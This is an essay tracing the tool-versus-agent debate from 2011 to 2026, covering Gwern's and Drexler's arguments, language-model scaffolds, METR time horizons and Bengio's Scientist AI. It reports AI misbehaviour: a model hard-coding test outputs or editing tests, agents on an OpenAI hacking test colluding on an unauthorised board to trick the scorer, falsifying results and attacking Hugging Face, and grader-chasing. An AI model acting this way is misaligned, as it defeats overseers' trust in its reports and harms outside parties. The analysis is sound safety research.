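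Gwern even doubted that Google Maps was a tool. Google wants visitors and advertising income, and he was sure that it constantly ran experiments on users to get more of both. Drivers who follow the app's directions also change the traffic, which their phones then report back to Google. He called the result a "secret agent". But the agent he described consists of Google, its software and the drivers together, whereas Karnofsky had been asking whether the program itself chooses routes to bring about some result in the world.

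Gwern therefore expected people to prefer agents unless they were considerably worse. He allowed that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, attributing the shift from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". The chess and YouTube cases show that the incentives are real, but not that they are inexorable. The law already requires human approval for many profitable activities, such as prescribing drugs.

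### Why acting might make a system more intelligent

Gwern's more original claim was that tools would also be less intelligent than agents. A system learns and computes more efficiently if it can choose what to work on, and he argued that the methods used to teach a system to act can also teach it to make these choices. His examples ranged from choices within a single calculation, which take effect inside the system, to choices of laboratory experiments, which take effect in the outside world.

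| What the system chooses | Example | Where the choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to use | A translation program gives more weight to the important words ("attention") | Inside the computer |
| How long to compute | A network spends more steps on a hard image than on an easy one | Inside the computer |
| How to train | A program adjusts the size of each correction during training | Inside the computer |
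| Its own design | One neural network designs another | Inside the computer |
| Which data to learn from | A program requests the labels that would teach it most ("active learning") | Inside if the labels are on file, outside if it asks people or searches the web |
| Which games to play | AlphaGo plays against itself | Inside the computer |
| Which experiments to run | A robot arm tries a grip, then adjusts it | Outside |

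The mathematics is clearest for active learning. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 doses of an insecticide in rising order, and every dose above some unknown point kills mosquitoes. If it tests doses at random, it will need many hundreds of tests to locate that point exactly. A program that always picks the middle of the remaining range needs about ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are chosen at random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are chosen well. Gwern took this result from a survey by Burr Settles, who gives it for a toy problem. Real tests give noisy results and rarely have such a clear boundary, so the reduction in tests is usually smaller.

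The robot arm illustrates a different difficulty. Suppose a successful grip takes ten movements in the right order, with ten possibilities for each. A random sequence succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so a large file of random attempts would probably contain no successes, and a program that only studied the file could never learn to grip. If the arm can sense whether each movement brings it closer, it needs at most ten attempts per movement, or 100 in all. Without such feedback, an agent may get stuck too. Gwern mentions *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with such rare rewards that simple learning agents made almost no progress.

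Another problem for tools is that records of human behaviour leave out the mistakes people know how to avoid. A Go program that learns only from human games may respond badly to a "ladder", a doomed sequence of moves that good players don't play out. One wrong reply then leads to positions even less like those in the records. An agent that practises by itself will make such mistakes and learn from them. Gwern wrote that a tool might therefore be safe in the sense of not being an agent, but "very unsafe because it is dumb" outside routine use.

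He also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so it should do at least as well as any tool, and better wherever acting helps. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from its experiments. He also admitted that agents were harder to build and could need much more computing power to train. The proof is about performance, so it doesn't show which system is safer.

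The table shows how much of this a tool could adopt. Karnofsky defined a tool by what it does with its answer, so a map program that uses attention and searches longer on difficult routes is still a tool. So is a Go program that has played millions of games against itself and then only suggests moves. Gwern listed AlphaGo's practice under actions outside the agent, but it took place entirely in simulation. For problems that a computer can simulate well, his evidence shows that good tools will contain parts that make choices, but not that the tools must also act in the world.

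Gwern would answer that an algorithm is separated from its surroundings by many layers rather than a sharp boundary, and that a system can do more the more of these layers it controls. This argument is most convincing for knowledge that has to come from outside the system, such as how a new insecticide behaves in a real village. Even then, a tool can ask people to run a trial, as Karnofsky had proposed, so its disadvantage is the time it spends waiting for them. The delay hardly matters if a useful answer takes one trial, but a tool will fall far behind if the answer takes thousands of quick trials, each depending on the last.

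### Drexler's alternative: services

The main alternative came from Drexler (2019), who argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could reach and exceed human ability in every field without anybody building a general agent. He expected this ability to come from a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, and called the end point "comprehensive AI services".

Translation was his example of such a service. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and then stops. Knowing more chemistry, history and psychology than any human might help it translate better, but it would have no reason to use that knowledge for anything except that text. If its developers reward quality and economy, they penalise computation spent on anything other than the translation.

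Bostrom had objected that nobody could write special software for every task. Drexler proposed automating that work. When a customer wanted something new, some services would interpret the request and ask for clarification, and others would design a system, test it, monitor it in use and improve it. AI would also speed up the research behind these services. Programs that searched for better network designs were already doing this in 2017, although people still had to define the range of designs they searched. AI technology could then improve faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. A translation service, for example, would not need the ability to develop AI.

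For a broad goal such as curing cancer, Drexler envisioned separate AI services that would model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while patients, doctors and regulators kept their present roles. The services could include agents with stable, limited tasks, such as driving a car, so he wasn't recommending only tools in Karnofsky's sense. He argued that a self-improving general agent would add almost nothing to what the services already provided, so the incentive to build one was "remarkably small".

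He accepted part of the argument about speed. Missile defence and some financial trading leave no time for a person to decide, and he expected AI to take over such decisions. But strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. A leader could pick one in a moment if necessary. This works as long as someone recognises that a decision is strategic. But many small decisions, each too minor for a leader's attention, can add up to a strategy.

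Drexler distinguished three ways people can be involved in basic AI research. Suppose a program tests 1,000 network designs overnight. Somebody who approves each design is participating, and slows the program down. Somebody who sets the target in the evening and judges the results in the morning is guiding it. Somebody who tracks how much computing power and information it uses, ready to step in, is monitoring it. Guiding and monitoring need not delay the work, but only because the program proceeds without approval of each design. Drexler thought this acceptable for basic research because such research has no direct effect on the outside world, and he expected much more human involvement in applications.

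Drexler also proposed keeping advice from becoming manipulative by scoring each plan on how well it would work if people followed it. Suppose plan A would succeed 90% of the time but only 40% of clients would accept it, while plan B would succeed 60% of the time and 90% would accept it. A system that scores the overall result chooses B, with 54% against 36%, and can raise its score further by making its advice more persuasive. A system that scores success given acceptance chooses A and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warned that competition might still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear, and the YouTube case suggests that he was right to worry.

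### Does this answer the argument from other builders?

Before the report came out, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had compared Drexler's view with those of Bostrom and Gwern. It noted that even if a safe tool was possible in theory, people might not be able to resist building an agent, especially if several organisations were competing. It added that a system made entirely of specialised tools might itself take on the properties of an agent. Drexler shared this second concern, writing that services working together might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that the conditions for avoiding it needed further study.

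Drexler disputed only one part of the argument that others will build agents anyway, the claim that an agent gives its owner much more than a tool does. If he is right, fewer companies and governments will want general agents. But he agreed that powerful AI services would make such agents easier to build, and he expected many people to be able to develop AI. Because so many people dream of creating AGI, he thought somebody probably would "unless actively prevented". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post from August 2019, summarised him as assuming that someone would eventually build a general agent "if only for the lulz".

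Drexler granted that general agents would probably exist, and relied on AI services to contain them. He imagined AI systems competing to invent attacks and defences in simulations whose physics favoured the attackers, while the defenders had far more resources. Security services would then deploy the successful defences before any dangerous agent appeared, watch for suspicious physical activity, and block it. An agent far more intelligent than people would have much less of an advantage if equally intelligent defenders with far more resources already existed.

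This works only if the services arrive first. Drexler had good reasons to expect they could, since the technology needed for a self-improving agent would also be useful for building services. But building the defences in time and running them also takes political agreement, and he set those questions aside as thorny. Tallinn had put the chance that narrow AI would prevent AGI well below 50%, but Drexler's plan required only containing general agents after they appeared.

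The defences also have to work nearly every time. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous agent, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 50 out of 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the chance for each agent is 99.9%, the chance of stopping all 50 rises to about 95%. Every owner who decides that a general agent isn't worth building makes this easier, so the containment plan depends partly on Drexler being right about the incentives.

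## Language models, from predictors to agents, 2020–2026

In 2012 no system was general enough to show whether AGI would arrive as a tool, or whether its owners would then turn it into an agent. Large language models, which are programs that predict text, made both forecasts testable. From 2020 people used a single model to answer questions, write essays and draft computer code. At first these models closely resembled the tool Karnofsky had described. By the end of 2026 similar models were operating other programs for hours at a time, and a group of them had broken into an outside company's systems.

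### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model starts out as a predictor. It is trained on a huge amount of existing text, and at each point it gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment). If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*. For example, if the text reads "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" 80% gets a penalty of 0.22, while one that gave it 5% gets 3.0. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the predictions.

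A language model writes by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers train it further on sample conversations, so that the likely continuation of a question is a helpful answer. The system is a tool because a person reads the answer and decides what to do.

To make it an agent, a programmer adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to other programs:

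```
repeat until the model writes DONE:
    TEXT = the model's continuation of RECORD
    RESULT = run any command in TEXT
    add TEXT and RESULT to RECORD
```

Suppose someone asks a model to fix a web page that shows the wrong date. The model writes a command to open the page's code, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the code to the record. The model then continues the record, which now includes the code, by writing a correction. The scaffold tests the page and adds the result, and if the test fails, the loop repeats. Tallinn's "master program" of 2011 had nearly the same form. If one more line of code makes the scaffold ask a person before running each command, the system leaves every action to people and is a tool again.

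Early loops of this kind were easy to write, but they often got stuck, partly because errors accumulate. If a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step has a 98% chance of being right, the task succeeds 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 78% of the time. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes does better, but it has to learn how, and most text shows finished work with the mistakes already removed.

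Developers therefore add reinforcement learning on completed tasks. In a simple version, the model attempts the same task eight times and a program checks each result. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25, and the choices in the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over many thousands of tasks, the model learns which sequences of actions tend to pass.

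Models trained to pass tests have also sometimes learned to pass them without doing the intended task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In coding tasks, the model occasionally wrote programs that returned the exact values a test expected without solving the problem, or changed the test, though nobody had asked it to. A model trained to pass tests no longer fits the definition of a predictor, because its score depends on the effects of its output.

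### What each step costs

The scaffold takes little work to write for anyone who can program and has access to a model. A defender of Gwern's forecast recalled that in June 2020 it took only weeks for somebody to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. It helps if the developer has trained the model to use other programs. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, updated its measurements of agents, it left out some old models, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 needed significant changes to the scaffold.

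Only a large developer can do reinforcement learning on a leading model, because it requires control of the model's weights, a large collection of tasks with automatic checks, and enough computers to run many long attempts at each task. The tasks are also hard to produce. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures, gives a success rate of only 29% for agents that OpenAI's researchers asked to build environments for training and testing models.

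Tallinn was therefore right that the loop is trivial, but a competent agent needed more. Under a tool-only policy, a company that sells access to a pure predictor still lets its customers build clumsy agents. If the company has also trained the model to complete tasks, its customers can build good ones in an afternoon, even if the company's own product only answers questions.

### The 2023 attempt to score the forecasts

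*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* appeared in 2023, when chatbots were popular and few people used agents for serious work. It compared Karnofsky's claim that tool-AGI should be the default picture with Yudkowsky's reply and Gwern's later forecast that agents would be more intelligent and more valuable. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in text generators so early, but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right, because people were turning the generators into agents as fast as they could.

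Others who took up the question disagreed. One reader thought both camps had been fairly wrong. AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected, yet it was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised this reader, who would have expected that much generality to require agency. Another thought development was heading by default toward the agents MIRI had worried about. This view would be proved wrong if, after five more years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, even though nobody had coordinated to slow agents down. Agents that take long series of actions are already in use, so that reader has effectively been proved right two years early.

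The discussion also turned to safety. In 2017 Soares, then at MIRI, had described how hard it would be to get a machine to fill a cauldron. A machine that maximises the chance of a full cauldron keeps pouring and floods the room, because more water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* expected that a robot running a language model would simply fill the cauldron sensibly, and stop if asked. Another explained that the model had learned from human writing that people who say "fill the cauldron" don't mean "at any cost".

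This is a point in favour of agents built from language models, and nobody on either side in 2012 predicted it. Reinforcement learning may weaken it, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's new model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. He found that it pursued whatever an AI grader would score highly, and that "mission creep" was common. This is one reviewer's impression, but it describes a system that is better at passing checks than at following intentions. In 2023, the bluntest commenter thought common sense in language models wouldn't matter if somebody trained a powerful planner with a simple goal.

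### Where the intelligence comes from

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disagreed with Gwern about what makes these systems intelligent. He argued that training a model to make predictions on a fixed set of data is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that had taken 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top that turned it into a useful chatbot. He accepted that people would build agents and that the agents would be useful, and he didn't claim that humans must always be in the loop.

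Developments in the early 2020s supported Barak's view on this point. Gwern had expected systems that act to become more intelligent than systems that don't, but the first broadly capable models learned from text that people had written. Later evidence is more mixed, because reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics.

Barak's figure is less reassuring for policy, because it supports the claim that work on tools shortens the path to agents. If the predictor takes 99.9% of the computation, anyone who has one needs little more computation to finish the product. GPT-3.5's adapter only made a chatbot, and training an agent for long tasks takes far more computation, but the predictor is still the largest investment, and builders of tools and builders of agents would both make it.

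About a decade after Karnofsky's essay, Gwern thought his own forecast had held up. He compared agency to a security hole in software, which is present by default and difficult to keep out of any interesting system. He also cited military drones, saying that promises that humans would always authorise an attack had collapsed within a decade. The defender who recalled the 2020 experiment argued that language models learn from text written by people with goals, so a good imitation of that text includes plans.

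A critic of this view replied that language models show no drive to change the world, and that they only respond to what they are given and then stop. Both sides can be right, because they meant different things by agency. An agent in Karnofsky's sense needs only a goal and the means to act on it, and a user and a scaffold supply both. But a model that does nothing once the loop ends is easier to stop than the agents SI had in mind.

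### The planning overhang

One argument from 2024 was that good tools might make later agents more dangerous. Systems that plan and forecast well had arrived before systems that pursue goals. Any later agent could consult them, so it would begin with planning ability it hadn't had to develop. People had once expected the first agents to be weak at everything, which would have given the world time to learn from their failures. The argument's term for the agent's head start in planning was "planning overhang", by analogy with the computing overhang that Muehlhauser had warned about.

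It also claimed that better tools can help agents more than people. Suppose a person scores 100 at planning, an agent scores 20 on its own, and each uses the better of their own plan and the tool's.

| Tool's planning score | Person's best plan | Agent's best plan |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 |

Until the tool surpasses human level, only the agent benefits. Even research that makes language models easier to understand could have this effect if it mainly makes them better planners. The tentative conclusion was that people should perhaps speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first agents would be weak.

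The table leaves out the time a person saves with a merely adequate plan, which is most of what people pay for. The recommendation also depends on a long gap between good planners and good agents. In practice, developers turned the planners into agents, and the agents made their early mistakes in public, which the argument was meant to bring about. SI's side had been warning since 2011 that anyone who connects a tool to a loop can use its planning ability, and only this narrower warning still holds.

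### How long a task agents can finish

In late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look anything up on the internet. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic was saying Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app.

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and security tasks, has each agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form,

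chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can run. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear tests, and the human times are for somebody new to the project.

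*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying another outlet's report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

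The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those task times as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

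The agents did much worse on the same update's tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to take. Drexler had expected people to keep making strategic decisions because quality matters more than speed there, and in 2026 they also had reason to do so because models were worse at making them.

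### The same agents on real work

AI companies' internal figures are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the type of work.

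| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real internal work. He got about nine minutes for Google and, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have given a figure 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's way of measuring human time may account for up to a factor of ten, since an expert who knows a project can be that much faster than a newcomer, but that would still leave a factor of about three. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations.

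An agent that fails half the time needs someone to catch its failures, which is a reason to keep people involved that the economic case for agents had underrated. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours, far more than anyone could follow step by step, so OpenAI's staff aren't approving each action. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. In Drexler's terms, they were guiding the work or monitoring it. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some researchers said agents had contributed important ones.

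AI is also speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of it came from researchers who used models as assistants and stayed in control themselves, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

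The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. But if METR is even partly right, AI working under human direction is helping its developers build better agents sooner, which SI's side could only assert would happen in 2012.

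### Who uses agents, and why developers build them

Businesses have adopted agents more slowly than chatbots. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. They defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

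Of all respondents, 47% said they were scaling chatbots across the whole organisation, and about 20% said the same of agents. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was still 37%, and about a fifth said running costs limited their use. These are managers' descriptions of their own companies, and "scaling" doesn't indicate how many actions an agent takes without approval. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that competition quickly forces everyone to give up tools.

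The developers have been open about their reasons for building agents, and If Anyone Builds It collects their statements from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Microsoft announced an "age of AI agents", xAI used similar language about its Grok 3 model, and Google showed a system that could learn a task from one demonstration. According to the site, companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Its authors had predicted this development and have an interest in being right, but the companies' advertising is consistent with their account.

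### The forecasts in late 2026

| Forecast | Position in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably arrive as a tool (Karnofsky, 2012) | Looked good | Right about the first general systems, wrong about what developers would do next |
| No reasonable person will be tempted to connect the planner to the controls (Karnofsky, 2011) | Already doubtful | Wrong |
| A trivial loop turns an oracle into an agent (Tallinn, 2011) | Easy to do, with poor results | Right once developers had trained models on completed tasks |
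| Agents will be more useful than tools (Gwern, 2016) | Unproven | Right for much coding and other checkable work, unproven for judgement |
| Systems that act will be more intelligent (Gwern, 2016) | Looked wrong | Mixed, since prediction came first and reinforcement learning added to it |
| There will be little incentive to build general agents (Drexler, 2019) | Unclear | Wrong about developers, partly right about their customers |

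Karnofsky's main forecast was about AGI, and nobody can settle it yet because people still disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. His supporters can fairly say that he described the chatbots of 2023 better than SI did. But a tool-only policy requires that tools not become agents, and SI's side and Gwern did better on that question. The leading developers began turning their models into agents as soon as they could, and there is no sign that the distinction itself held them back.

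The first three premises of the argument from other builders look stronger than they did in 2012. Agents are worth more to their owners in at least some work, tools and agents share most of their development, and many groups can now add a scaffold to a model. Far fewer groups can train a leading model, so there are fewer capable builders than one might infer from the number of agents in use. These changes don't show how dangerous an agent is compared with a tool.

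### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence on that question comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

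Summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. Hundreds of them were soon obtaining data from the company or looking for deeper access.

The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent deliberately falsified results, but the examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour, but these accounts don't describe a wish for power. The behaviour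 they describe resembles the cheating that Anthropic had reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it happened on a far larger scale and harmed a third party.

Reinforcement learning may have caused the behaviour, since it rewards whatever passes the check, but nobody has established this. According to The Decoder, METR has urged independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The July investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during one week, not OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

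The incident supports Karnofsky's view that a tool is safer than an agent. A tool with the same abilities might have proposed breaking into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to read the proposal and carry it out, and almost anyone at OpenAI would have refused. The incident is weaker evidence about the plans that worried Armstrong, because a person reading a description of those plans wouldn't see the harm. No one could have approved each command from more than a thousand agents, so a tool-only rule would have required a much smaller test or a different one.

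A law that let companies sell only tools, but left them free to train and test agents privately, wouldn't have prevented the attack. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

### Harm from systems that leave the action to people

Tools also cause harm, but in a different way from agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system does something its makers didn't intend. With a tool, a person always takes the last step. For example, the software used to make a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering did what its user wanted, and a person decided to publish the video.

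The person taking the last step may also do harm without intending to. A lender who follows a program's biased score harms the applicants, and human approval helps little if the lender can't see the bias. The McKinsey survey found milder harms, with 47% of middle managers and other employees below executive level reporting at least one negative effect of using AI at work. The possible effects included mental fatigue and a reduced ability to think critically. Gwern had expected similar effects in people who spend their days approving a machine's suggestions.

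According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the AI Incident Database records more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They include crashes by self-driving cars as well as biased hiring and misinformation, so the total mixes agents with tools. Separate counts would still be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each. If tools caused 1,000 harmful incidents in a billion uses and agents caused ten in a million, tools would have caused 100 times as many incidents, but each use of an agent would be ten times as likely to cause one.

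Differences in severity further complicate the comparison. One fake video may mislead millions of people or nobody, and the Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident or 700. Some incidents are also easier to detect than others. OpenAI's agents left transcripts that investigators could read, but a person who acts on bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and is even less likely to report it.

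The agents in the July attack also differed from public chatbots in more than their ability to act. They ran on a newer model than most chatbots, in a test that asked them to hack, whereas public chatbots normally have safeguards against requests for help with hacking. A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks and safeguards, once with a person approving every action and once without. It would also have to include harmful plans that look harmless, because Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about those.

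## Designs that predict and do not act, 2025–2026

A scaffold that requires permission before every command turns an agent back into a tool, but the model inside may still have learned to pursue whatever its training rewarded. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, wants to train a model, which he calls Scientist AI, to estimate probabilities without learning to pursue goals. His proposal is the most detailed plan so far for a very powerful tool. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, and LawZero was still working on it in late 2026.

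### Which parts of an agent it leaves out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), LawZero's non-technical overview, divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A weather forecaster, for example, knows a great deal about storms but can't steer one, and her forecast doesn't depend on whether she wants rain.

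Scientist AI would keep an agent's intelligence but limit its goals and its ability to act. It would report probabilities and explanations, and would be trained without any incentive to favor one outcome over another. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio adds that it should keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one answer to the next.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Suppose malaria deaths have risen in a district, and a minister asks whether a new insecticide would halve them. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

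| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of halving deaths if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes resist the old insecticide | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Fewer people sleep under nets | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Clinics now record more of the deaths | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The answer is 58%, the sum of the last column. The table also shows that the most useful experiment would be testing local mosquitoes for resistance, since the result would raise or lower the largest contribution, so the minister should probably do that first. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design experiments this way without reinforcement learning. This partly answers Gwern's claim that a system has to act to learn efficiently, though people still have to run the experiments.

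They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. To stop a forecast from influencing an election, for example, they suggest asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect.

### Separating facts from claims

Ordinary language models learn by prediction too, but they predict what people would write. Given a story about a computer facing shutdown, a model is likely to continue it with the computer pleading for its life. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Developers then often train models on human approval, which also rewards them for pleasing people.

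LawZero announced the formal version of the plan in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The plan starts by relabelling the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides records into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a statement by a particular source.

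If 40 websites say that a herb cures malaria, the data record only that the websites say so. "The herb cures malaria" is a separate statement whose truth is unknown. During training, the predictor has to give it a probability that fits the websites, the clinical trials and the rest of the data. A second component, the Explainer, generates further statements that might account for the records, such as "the websites copied one press release". The predictor estimates how likely each is, and the system can show these statements to a user as its reasons.

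In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claimed that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This claim depends on whether the predictor learns what the "fact" label means in subjects like politics, where the data contain few direct measurements. His team treats this as an assumption to test, such as by checking whether paraphrases and translations of a question get the same answer.

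### A score that no answer can change

The predictor, *Q*, takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, *P*, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from a broad prior *P*₀ and learning the fixed dataset *D*:

*P*(answer | context) = *P*₀(answer | context, *D*)

Training minimises an objective *J* with one requirement:

*J*(*P*) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every *Q* that differs from *P*

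So the only way to get a perfect score is to give the ideal reasoner's answer to every question. Bengio and colleagues call this honesty. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

They add a rule that nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions may reward or penalise a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule also covers consequences that somebody only predicts or hopes for. They call a predictor trained this way "disinterested".

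The example of the patient who dies because he believes his prognosis shows why the rule matters. Suppose 90 of 100 past patients survived after surgery. The penalty is again −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

| Forecast of survival | Average penalty on the 100 past patients | Average penalty if new patients hear it and act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 (they have surgery, and 90% survive) |
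| 1% | 4.15 | 0.01 (they give up, and all die) |

A developer who scores forecasts by what happens after their release would train the system to drive patients to despair, even if the scoring measured only accuracy. Scoring against past records avoids this problem because a forecast can't change them. A gloomy forecast scores very badly against those records, so training moves the system away from it.

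This removes the reward for manipulation during training, but somebody must still decide what to tell the next patient. Both forecasts in the table would come true if released. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold decide. It should look for a forecast that stays accurate after people hear it. If there are several, it picks one by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

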